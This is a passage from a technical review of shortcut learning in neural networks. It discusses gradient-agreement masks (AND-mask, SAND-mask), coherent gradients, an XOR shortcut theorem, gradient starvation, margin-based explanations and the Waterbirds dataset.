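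The shortcuts are different in every environment, but one linear rule works for them all. With 32 random vectors in 32 dimensions, a single set of weights can give exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other in every environment, so the rule classifies all 40,960 training examples correctly. It also has most of the properties engineers usually look for, such as small weights, a large margin between the classes and perfect accuracy on new examples from the same environments. The boundary between the spirals is highly curved and takes much longer to learn.

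The researchers trained networks with three or five hidden layers and tried several standard ways to prevent overfitting:

- Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training.
- L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of each batch.

None of these gave a test accuracy significantly above chance. They are designed to discourage complicated or fragile solutions, but the shortcut rule is simple and robust.

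Two other methods, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) and IRM, used the environment labels. DANN learns features from which a second network cannot tell the environments apart. It also did no better than chance, because the output of the linear shortcut rule is ±1 everywhere and does not reveal the environment. IRM did not reach perfect accuracy either. The same output satisfies IRM's constraint, since one classifier is optimal on it in every environment. This agrees with the count by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which would require more than 32 environments for 32 shortcut features.

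The AND-mask was the only method with perfect test accuracy. The best setting required unanimous agreement, and the most robust results came from combining the mask with L1 or L2 regularisation. Because a new network has random weights, some of its neurons respond to the shortcuts by accident, and regularisation helps to shrink those weights.

The paper also examined the gradients of untrained networks, using 16 environments. Shuffling the spiral coordinates between examples left only the shortcut signal, and shuffling the shortcuts left only the spiral signal. The ordinary average gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the spiral signal, so it did contain information about the mechanism, at least at the start of training. The shortcut signal was larger, but it faded as the mask's threshold rose towards 1, and most of the remaining components then contained spiral signal. An opposite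 mask, which kept only the components on which environments disagreed, reduced the correlation with the spirals.

### Averaging also favors what environments share

Judging by the best of five runs, plain averaging learned the spirals without any mask once there were 1,024 environments. This is a problem for a strong version of the argument, in which averaging does nothing to favor what environments have in common.

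Suppose each environment has a shortcut with its own parameter, whose gradient is 20 in that environment and zero in the others. The mechanism has a gradient of 1 in every environment. Averaging divides each shortcut's gradient by the number of environments but leaves the mechanism's at 1, so each shortcut's average gradient is 2 with 10 environments and 0.2 with 100.

However, the mechanism becomes dominant more slowly than you would expect from these numbers, because there are 100 shortcuts. A small step lowers the pooled loss in proportion to the sum of the squared average gradients. The shortcuts contribute 100 × 0.2² = 4 to this sum and the mechanism contributes 1, so the shortcuts account for 80% of the initial fall in the loss. The two contributions are equal only at 400 environments. The result is the same on average if the shortcuts use the same parameters but their gradients point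 in random directions, which is closer to the spirals dataset.

The network's flexibility probably delays the change further. A single linear rule can usually fit 32-dimensional random shortcuts in up to about 64 environments, but rarely in many more. Plain averaging still failed with well over 64 environments. A network with hundreds of hidden neurons can fit different groups of environments with different rules, which would be a patchwork in the paper's sense.

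Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, used the tendency of averaging to strengthen shared directions to answer a different question, namely why networks that are able to memorise their training data often generalise anyway. Suppose there are two examples, a and b, and the network can improve on each in two equally good ways. One way is specific to the example, and the other is common to both. The total gradient is then

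g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

where g_a and g_b are the specific parts and g_ab is the common part. The common part counts twice, so training changes the network mostly in ways that help both examples. According to this "coherent gradients" hypothesis, those changes also generalise better, because they would be much the same if any one example were missing.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) describes a model trained on four examples, each with one private feature and one feature common to all four. The weights start at zero, and the weight on the common feature grows four times as fast as each of the others, so training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the common feature and 0.2 on each private one. On a fifth example, which has the common feature and a new private one, the model outputs 0.8 of the correct value, whereas a model that had memorised the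 four examples would output zero.

They also measured coherence in a large image classifier, ResNet-50, as the average number of examples that benefit from a single example's contribution to a training step. In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, this number was around 20 while the loss was falling and peaked at about 40. It was much lower when they replaced the photographs with random noise. In another network, AlexNet, random data also produced a surprisingly high peak, and the contrast with real data was clear only in the early layers. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes the same researchers' earlier conclusion that the connection between coherence and generalisation "is complicated".

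The hypothesis is compatible with the spirals result, because a pattern that many examples share may still be a shortcut. In the spirals dataset, 1,280 examples share each shortcut, which makes it far stronger than the quirks of any single example. In the cow photographs, a green background appears with 85% of the cows, so it is almost as common as the shape of a cow. Averaging favors patterns that are common in the pool, including invariant ones, but an invariant pattern may need to be much more common than the shortcuts to make up for being harder to learn.

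### Wrong and random labels

Mislabelled data provide a cleaner test of whether combining gradients differently can prevent memorisation. Chatterjee trained a network on MNIST digits after randomly permuting the labels of 0% to 100% of the images. The network eventually fitted all the training labels in every case, but it learned the correctly labelled images sooner. With 75% noise, the wrongly labelled images dominated the gradient from the start. Chatterjee attributes this to their number, since each has little in common with the others. In the calculation above, 100 weak shortcuts stay ahead of one mechanism for the same reason.

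In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme gradients for each parameter within each batch of 100 images. When the clipping affected at least two images at each end of the range, training accuracy never exceeded the proportion of correct labels. This is strong evidence that a few extreme gradients at a time cause memorisation, although heavy clipping also made accuracy fall later in training.

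Parascandolo and colleagues obtained similar results with the AND-mask on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They treated every photograph as its own environment and used batches of 80. With completely random labels, ordinary training memorised the dataset, but raising the mask's threshold even slightly prevented this. With the original labels, networks trained with a low threshold still learned and generalised, while higher thresholds lowered training and test accuracy.

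With 25% of the labels randomised, the best threshold was 0.2, which requires at least 48 of the 80 gradients to have the same sign. Random signs would meet this condition about 9% of the time. Ordinary training memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early, then declined. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. On the mislabelled training images, the masked network matched the given labels less often than chance, because it usually predicted the true class.

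These experiments show that the mask can block patterns specific to single images, but they don't test it on shortcuts that many images share. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that treating each image as an environment could help there too. If grass appears in only 80% of cow photographs, while the cow should appear in all of them, they reason that one dataset is enough to show that grass is not what makes a cow. They acknowledge that this is a stricter idea of invariance than IRM's and that it could fail if some photographs labelled "cow" contain no cow. The coloured digits have a similar problem, because shape agrees with the label in 75% of training images and colour in 85%, so a threshold on agreement between individual images would remove shape first.

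### Imitating a CoinRun player

The paper's last experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The backgrounds, characters and layouts vary between levels, but the physics and the goal stay the same. Parascandolo and colleagues trained an expert player on the full range of levels. They then trained a second network to imitate the expert, using 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels, and tested it on states from 2,000 new levels. Imitation is an ordinary prediction task, so it is easier to study than reinforcement learning, where the network learns from the game's rewards.

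Standard software adds up the gradients within a batch before they can be compared, so the researchers used a different version of the mask. They drew each batch from one randomly chosen level and kept a running average of the sign of each gradient component. They changed a parameter only if this average was far enough from zero, meaning that its gradients from recent levels mostly had the same sign.

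They ran 1,024 trials with the mask and 1,024 without it. The ten best runs with the mask had a lower test loss than the ten best without it. The comparison uses each run's lowest test loss, so it shows what the mask can achieve when the settings and stopping point are chosen well. Test loss measures how closely the network imitated the expert's choices, not how well it played.

### What agreement in sign can miss

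A feature's gradients can have the same sign in two environments even when the feature is more useful in one than in the other. In the river regression, the gauge helps in both valleys, so at first increasing its weight reduces the error in both. Suppose we start from zero weights, take small steps and update a weight only when its gradients have the same sign in both valleys. The weight on the gauge rises to about 0.58, where the mask blocks it because any further increase would raise the error in the valley with s = 1. The weight on the rainfall settles at about 0.42. This solution is closer to the invariant predictor than the pooled solution, which has a weight of 0.83 on the gauge, but it still depends heavily on the shortcut.

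The result depends on the valley where the gauge is least useful. If we replace s = 1 with s = 0.1, the weight on the gauge stops at about 0.16. This may explain why the AND-mask did about as well as IRMv1 in Aubin and colleagues' larger version of this regression, where one environment had a variance of 0.1.

The AND-mask's performance also depends on how the data are represented. Aubin and colleagues tested it on a linear imitation of the spirals, with three environments. The mask's average error was about 34%, compared with 48% for ERM, although results varied widely between repetitions. They then applied the same random rotation to all the inputs, which mixes the mechanism and the shortcuts without removing any information. The mask's error rose to about 47%, but rotation had no such effect on IRMv1.

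The mask compares gradients one parameter at a time, so its result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradients are (1, 5) in one environment and (1, −5) in another. The mask keeps the first component, which is shared, and removes the second. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradients become roughly (4.2, 2.8) and (−2.8, −4.2). Both components now differ in sign, so the mask removes them both, including the part of the gradient that the environments share. The original spirals dataset avoids this problem because the mechanism and the shortcuts occupy separate inputs.

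*Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026) addresses a related problem in images. Its method uses gradients from several domains to compress a dataset into a small number of synthetic images. Gradient agreement at a particular pixel means little when objects appear in different places, so the method measures agreement at each spatial frequency, which describes a pattern across the whole image.

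Another approach penalises differences between the environments' gradients instead of masking the gradients. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) adds the variance of the gradients to the loss and reports competitive results on the linear classification problems. Aubin and colleagues found that this penalty did no better than ERM on most of their problems, so its advantage is uncertain.

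### Dead zones and the SAND-mask

Parascandolo and colleagues call their AND-mask "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications". *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) identifies several problems with it, including "dead zones", regions where the mask blocks a parameter. If gradient signs were random and the mask required them all to agree, it would block a parameter 75% of the time with three environments and 99.997% of the time with 16.

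On the spirals, the AND-mask failed without momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update over into the next ones, which lets a parameter keep moving through a dead zone. Accuracy also fell when Shahtalebi and colleagues added noise to the spiral coordinates, and it varied with the network's random starting weights. Noise hurts because the mask ignores the size of gradients, so a tiny gradient with the wrong sign from one environment can stop a parameter from updating even when all the other environments strongly agree.

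Their alternative, the SAND-mask, gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1:

m_j = max(0, tanh((A_j − τ)/σ_j²))

Here A_j is the absolute value of the average sign, and σ_j² is the variance of the gradients divided by the square of their mean. With τ = 0.9, gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a weight of almost 1, while gradients of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9 have a weight of about 0.18. The weight is still zero whenever A_j is below τ, so avoiding dead zones requires a lower τ.

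Shahtalebi and colleagues tested the methods on a version of the spirals with 16 environments. They chose the settings in two ways, using either held-out data from the training environments or data from the test environment.

| Method | Test accuracy, settings chosen on training environments | Test accuracy, settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
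| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

The 94.2% for ERM conflicts with the original experiment, where no setting of the standard methods did significantly better than chance. The number of environments differed, and other details of training may have too. Under some settings, then, networks learned the spirals even with averaged gradients. The AND-mask's main advantage here was that good performance on the training environments was a useful guide to performance on new ones, while with ERM it was no guide at all. The SAND-mask lost this advantage.

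The advantage also disappeared on more realistic images. On DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, average accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 65.5% for the AND-mask and 64.6% for the SAND-mask when settings were chosen on the training environments. The order was the same when they were chosen on the test environments. These datasets have far fewer environments than the spirals, so agreement between gradient signs is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since random signs agree a quarter of the time with three environments.

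The SAND-mask improved on the AND-mask for coloured digits, with 62.3% against 58.6%, but only when the settings were chosen using the test environment, and IRM reached 67.7% under the same conditions. Shahtalebi and colleagues also note that masks in general change the updates but not the loss, so even after a network has learned the invariant rule, any remaining training loss continues to push its parameters away from that rule.

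### Later uses of gradient agreement

Masks have had some success in narrower applications. Vera and colleagues used the AND-mask for a medical imaging technique that reconstructs pictures of tissue from sound waves that laser pulses produce. Their simulated environments differed in the number and position of the sensors, the angle they covered and the speed of sound. The mask did not reduce reconstruction quality and sometimes improved it.

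*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also uses gradient agreement, but to decide which weights to remove from a network. About every 100 steps, it compares the signs of each weight's gradients across domains, and it tends to keep the weights whose gradients agree. *DGS-MLDG* (2026) trains detectors of fake speech on some domains while checking each update on others. When the training and checking gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part from one of them. Altering the training gradient instead of the checking gradient made the detector significantly worse, probably because even the conflicting part of the training gradient can contain information that the detector needs for the basic task.

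In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) apply the idea to distillation, in which a small language model learns from the worked solutions of a larger one. They used GPT-4.5 to write four versions of each reasoning problem, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with the same logical structure. For each parameter, their method computes the variance V of the four gradients and multiplies the average gradient by exp(−τV). The update therefore shrinks gradually as the gradients disagree more, instead of being blocked.

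The paper reports the following accuracies on out-of-distribution problems from ARB, a benchmark of advanced reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| Four domains, plain averaging | 75.1% |
| Four domains, AND-mask | 77.3% |
| Four domains, gradual mask | 79.4% |

Adding the rewritten problems while still averaging the gradients accounted for 10 of the 14.3 percentage points. The rewriting changes the vocabulary but keeps the logic, so the four gradients share the logic, and plain averaging already strengthens it. The mask added the other 4.3 points.

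These figures need independent confirmation. Replacing the gradual mask with the AND-mask lowers accuracy by exactly 2.1 points on each of three benchmarks, which is surprisingly regular. The paper's reference list also has the wrong authors for the SAND-mask. A separate problem is that the gradual mask depends on the scale of the gradients. Halving the gradients divides V by four and weakens the mask, even though the relative disagreement between domains is unchanged.

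## An exclusive-or rule beside a linear shortcut: which is learned first

In the spirals dataset, the shortcut and the mechanism fit the training examples equally well. Suppose instead that the shortcut is wrong on some examples and the mechanism is right on all of them. The mechanism then has the lowest loss, but gradient descent may still learn the shortcut first and make almost no progress on the mechanism for most of training.

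*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a simple dataset. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule y = −x₁x₂, which gives +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. The third number, x₃, equals the label in the majority group and differs from it in the minority group, which makes up a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. A network that copies x₃ is right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example.

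The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the average of the neurons' outputs after each is multiplied by an output weight a. Four neurons are enough for the XOR rule. Two respond to x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and have positive output weights, and two respond to x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ and have negative output weights. Training uses new examples at every step, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

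### The shortcut's head start

At first the weights are small and random, so the outputs are close to zero and every example has about the same influence on the gradient. The push on a neuron's weight for x₃ is then a times the average of y·x₃ over all examples, with those on which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. Each neuron starts out active on about half the examples, so the push is about a(1/2 − λ).

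For x₁ the product is y·x₁ = −x₂, since x₁² = 1. This averages to zero unless the neuron's activity depends on x₂, which it does only slightly, through the small random weight w₂. The push on w₁ is therefore about 0.4a times the size of w₂/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's weight vector. With 100 inputs, w₂/‖w‖ is typically around 0.1. If λ = 0.1, the push is 0.4a on the shortcut's weight and about 0.04a on each of w₁ and w₂. With 10,000 inputs, the push on w₁ and w₂ drops to about 0.004a each. A neuron can learn to use x₃ by itself, but it needs some weight on x₂ before it can learn to use x₁, and vice versa.

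LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on x₃ flips sign if necessary to match the sign of its output weight. In the second, these two weights reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. This phase lasts about log log d/η steps for a learning rate of η, and by its end the network's answer is x₃ on almost every input. The weights for the XOR rule grow by a similar factor at each step, but they start much smaller. In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut's growth slows and the rule's growth almost stops.

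### Why the rule stalls

The margin m of an example is the network's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut gives the majority examples a large margin, they barely affect the weights, even though they all follow the XOR rule too.

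The minority examples have a margin of about −5 at this point, so their factor is 0.993, but there are few of them. If they make up one example in 1,000, the average factor is 0.999 × 0.0067 + 0.001 × 0.993, or about 0.008, compared with 0.5 at the start.

A neuron with a large positive weight on x₃ also has difficulty learning the rule, because it is active exactly when x₃ = 1. Among those inputs, x₂ is +1 half the time in both groups, so the gradient contributions to w₁ cancel. Even the examples that contradict the shortcut therefore barely move the neuron towards the rule.

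By the theorem, after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The same kind of network learns XOR in roughly that many steps when there is no shortcut. If the initial weights are not too small, the amount of data is also about the same. With smaller initial weights, the theorem requires much more data than XOR alone would need, and the network still doesn't learn the rule in that time.

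The main condition is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the minority group becomes a vanishing share of the data. The theorem covers only a fixed length of training, so it doesn't establish what happens later.

### When exceptions are more common

The shortcut's weights stop growing at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), where the many small gradients from the majority group balance the few large ones from the minority group. If λ stays constant as d grows, training reaches this margin and may overshoot it, after which the shortcut's weights shrink and the network has a chance to learn the rule.

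LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this with 100 inputs, ten neurons, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. In a run with λ = 0.1, the three phases appeared as predicted and the rule stayed suppressed. When λ was large enough, several neurons learned the rule around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly without forgetting the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in the rule and others in the shortcut, and more specialised in the rule when λ was larger.

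They call this evidence preliminary. It consists of small simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. The table applies that calculation to three values of λ, assuming that the neuron's weight on the rule starts at 0.001.

| Minority share λ | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Average gradient factor at that margin | Time until the rule overtakes the shortcut, relative to λ = 0.1 |
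|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.002 | 31 |

The delay grows quickly as exceptions become rarer. The true delays may be longer, because the calculation uses the proof's upper limit on the rule's growth in place of its actual growth.

### Statistical and geometric skews

XOR is harder to represent than a linear shortcut, but classifiers can use a shortcut even without this difference in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which the invariant feature is linear and predicts every label, while the shortcut is only partly predictive. They found two reasons why a linear classifier still uses the shortcut.

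One reason a classifier keeps some weight on a shortcut is that training stops too early, an effect called statistical skew. Suppose the invariant feature equals the label and the shortcut, also ±1, matches it in 90% of examples. Let u be the weight on the invariant feature and v the weight on the shortcut, and use the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins m. Then v quickly rises to ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, where the gradients from examples that match the shortcut and examples that don't cancel. Meanwhile, u keeps growing, but only as ln(0.6t), where t is the training time. The ratio v/u is about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. It tends to zero, but too slowly to get there in any practical amount of training. The classifier is still right on all the data here because u is larger than v. The remaining weight on the shortcut causes errors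 only if the shortcut takes larger values in a new environment.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundaries separate the classes or how widely they separate them. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

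The other reason, a geometric skew, would remain even with unlimited training time. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights of any classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. On both image datasets, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample includes more unusual images. The minority group is small, so the invariant feature can separate it with small weights. Using the shortcut for the majority group and the invariant feature for the minority therefore takes smaller weights than using the invariant feature for everything.

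Let r be the weight-vector length needed to separate the minority group using only invariant features, divided by the length needed for the whole dataset. For a shortcut of ±1, the max-margin classifier provably gives the shortcut a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so any example whose margin was 1 is misclassified. If r = 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

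### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, return to the difficulty of the rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one, while a "7-slab" feature, where the two classes alternate across seven intervals, needs six.

Researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many slab features, each of which could predict every label alone. Scrambling the linear feature at test time reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The researchers found the same pattern in images that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it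 had to use the vehicles.

Another test, closer to the XOR case, added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels. Networks trained on the 7-slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the noisy linear feature was also present, networks relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change this.

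This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which networks eventually learned the rule when exceptions were common enough. Memorisation may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, and their networks fitted 98% to almost 100% of it. The linear feature alone doesn't allow such a close fit, so the networks must have memorised many of the exceptions. A memorised exception has a positive margin and no longer pushes the network towards the complex features. In the XOR simulations, every batch contained new exceptions.

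Counting straight pieces works for these artificial datasets, but no one knows how to do it for the features in a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for lacking a general definition of a feature and offer one for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Gradient starvation

The idea that a quickly learned feature deprives others of gradient is older than the XOR theorem. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

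They prove that this happens under the logistic loss with weight decay, for two features of unequal strength that partly overlap in the same examples. The proof treats the network as a linear function of its parameters, an approximation that suits extremely wide networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof doesn't need this approximation. A small experiment with an ordinary network illustrates the effect. Two classes of points formed interlocking curves, and the network learned a curved boundary between them. When the experimenters moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line just fit between them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and weight decay didn't restore the curved boundary.

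Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. For a single example, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, this is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. Beyond that point, increasing the margin raises the loss, so the network can't gain by becoming more and more confident in the shortcut.

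On the coloured digits, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using environment labels, although Pezeshki and colleagues chose its settings using the test environment. The network still learned colour but relied on it with less confidence, so shape could outweigh it. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning the shortcut is harmless if the network also learns the mechanism. Learning both is a weaker goal than the invariance that IRM is designed to produce.

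### Large margins as the cause

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that shortcut learning arises because training with cross-entropy (the logistic loss or its many-class version) favors large margins. In their main example, one input equals the label, another is a shortcut of ±10 whose sign matches the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, and it fitted them all. When they reversed the shortcut's relation to the label, its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

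A variant with ten exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs shows why a preference for small weights can favor the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the invariant input needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A classifier that instead puts a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut gives ordinary examples a margin of 2 and exceptions a margin of −2. It can then memorise an exception by adding 0.003 times that exception's noise, multiplied by its label, to the weights. This raises the exception's margin by about 3, to about 1, and barely affects other examples. Memorising all ten adds about 0.09 to the shortcut's 0.04, so the sum of squares is about 0.13, much less than 1. But this classifier gets new exceptions wrong because their noise is different.

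Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the invariant feature when the shortcut is large enough and exceptions to it are rare enough. This can happen even with more examples than parameters, when engineers usually worry less about memorisation.

Puli and colleagues propose four losses that push every example towards the same margin. In their linear task, only the invariant input can make all the margins equal, since the shortcut raises some and lowers others. Squared error would also work there, because it is zero only when every margin is 1. Spectral decoupling, which they include among the four, has a similar effect.

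They tested these losses on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with blond hair as the target and gender as the shortcut. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of hair colour and gender a model handles worst, was 72.8% for ERM and between 79.4% and 82.8% for the four losses. When they chose the settings without using gender labels, ERM scored 57.5% and the four losses scored between 70.3% and 76.7%. Each figure is an average of two runs. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% for ERM on the same task, against 83.2% with spectral decoupling, but Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay alone could move ERM's result by more than 20 points.

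### Where the explanations conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about margins. Shah and colleagues object that networks use the simplest feature even when it leaves a very small margin, whereas Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to a preference for large margins. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in its hidden layers and a small one in the input. The two are the same in a linear classifier, so Puli and colleagues' account is most convincing there. It doesn't explain a theorem by Shah and colleagues in which a network with one hidden layer relies on a linear feature even though a slab feature would give a much larger margin.

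That theorem also uses a different loss, the hinge loss, whose gradient drops to zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so the problem is not specific to cross-entropy. Any loss whose gradient shrinks on examples the network already fits well could have a similar effect, which fits the starvation account better.

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early, but not why they fail to learn a more predictive feature later. It also can't explain, they say, why a network favors one of two linear features, as in their example. They show that this example violates an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory, yet spectral decoupling still works on it. They also argue, against Nagarajan and colleagues, that a positive weight on the shortcut doesn't by itself imply wrong answers, and they give a case where a classifier with such a weight has perfect test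 accuracy.

These objections limit where each explanation applies, but they don't refute it in its own setting. In the XOR case, simplicity explains why the network learns the shortcut first, and starvation explains why the rule doesn't catch up. Memorisation plays no part because the data are always new. With a fixed training set and many parameters, memorisation probably does contribute, and the preference for small weights can then make the shortcut permanent.

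### Batch size, noise and the choice of optimiser

The XOR theorem requires large batches, and smaller ones may weaken the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training examples as players. Each example pushes the network towards either the shortcut or the mechanism, and tends to switch to whichever push reduces its loss more. In this model, training on the full dataset at every step ends with all the examples pushing towards the shortcut, while training on small random batches ends with all of them pushing towards the mechanism. A small batch can by chance contain mostly examples that push towards the mechanism, which then reinforce one another.

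The model gives the network separate parts for the two features from the start and uses squared error, so it isn't directly comparable to the XOR theorem. Li and colleagues also ran experiments on coloured digits without flipped labels, so that shape determined the label. The examples' gradients separated mainly by colour after full-batch training, but mainly by digit after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.1% and 98.1% respectively, but the test was i.i.d., so the small difference is weak evidence about performance in new environments. More direct measurements showed that reliance on colour fell with smaller batches and rose when random noise was added to the images. The noise contains no information about the label, but it can obscure the mechanism and gives the network something to memorise.

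The optimiser also affects how the network divides its weight between features. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps. *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) replaces the square root with a variable power p. Adam has p = 0.5, and p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum. A negative p instead shrinks the steps of parameters with small gradients.

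In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on data with 60 stable features, 60 shortcut features of the same strength and 3,000 noise features. The four environments differed only in how the shortcuts related to the label. The power that gave the best accuracy in the other environments fell by almost 0.3 for each tenfold increase in the learning rate. At the highest learning rate, it was between −0.05 and −0.30, depending on the training environment. In the environment where the shortcuts tended to point to the wrong class, switching from the best non-negative power to the best negative power reduced the shortcut weights from 45% to 37% of the size of the stable features' weights.

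The accuracy gains were small, at most 0.9 percentage points on average across the other environments, and come from a single random seed and a fixed number of training steps. It may matter more in practice that a different optimiser did best on held-out data from the training environment. At the highest learning rate, the best power on that data was between 0.10 and 0.25 in all four cases, so an engineer who tuned the optimiser in the usual way would have chosen a setting that relied more on the shortcut.

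## Waterbirds on the wrong background: features that are learned but not used

In the XOR model, the network barely learns the rule while the shortcut dominates. With photographs, a network may instead learn to recognise both the object and the background, but give the background too much weight. Much of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

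The table shows the four groups, with accuracies from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) for a network trained with ERM and tested on new images.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

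Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set, was 97.3%. This average hides the problem because a network that got every waterbird on land wrong could still score 98.8% if it got everything else right. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6%. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported the same average but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%.

The background predicts the right label for 95% of the training images, while the bird should predict it for all of them. So the pooled loss doesn't penalise the invariant rule here, unlike in the river regression.

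### Simplify and memorise

Lopez-Paz suggests that networks trained to zero error quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples, then memorise the examples that contradict it. In the cows and camels example, the network would classify images by their background and memorise the few cows on beaches and camels on grass, so it would misclassify new exceptions.

The 2019 experiments on Waterbirds partly fit this hypothesis. After one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. After 300 passes, it was 100% and 60.0%. The final gap of 40 percentage points suggests that the network memorised many of the exceptions. But worst-group test accuracy also rose by 53 points, so the network did more than memorise. The background may also not be the only cause of the low accuracy after one pass. Waterbirds are rare in the training set,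 so a network early in training may label too many pictures as landbirds.

### When larger networks do worse

One way to protect the rare groups is to divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this reweighting works in models of different sizes.

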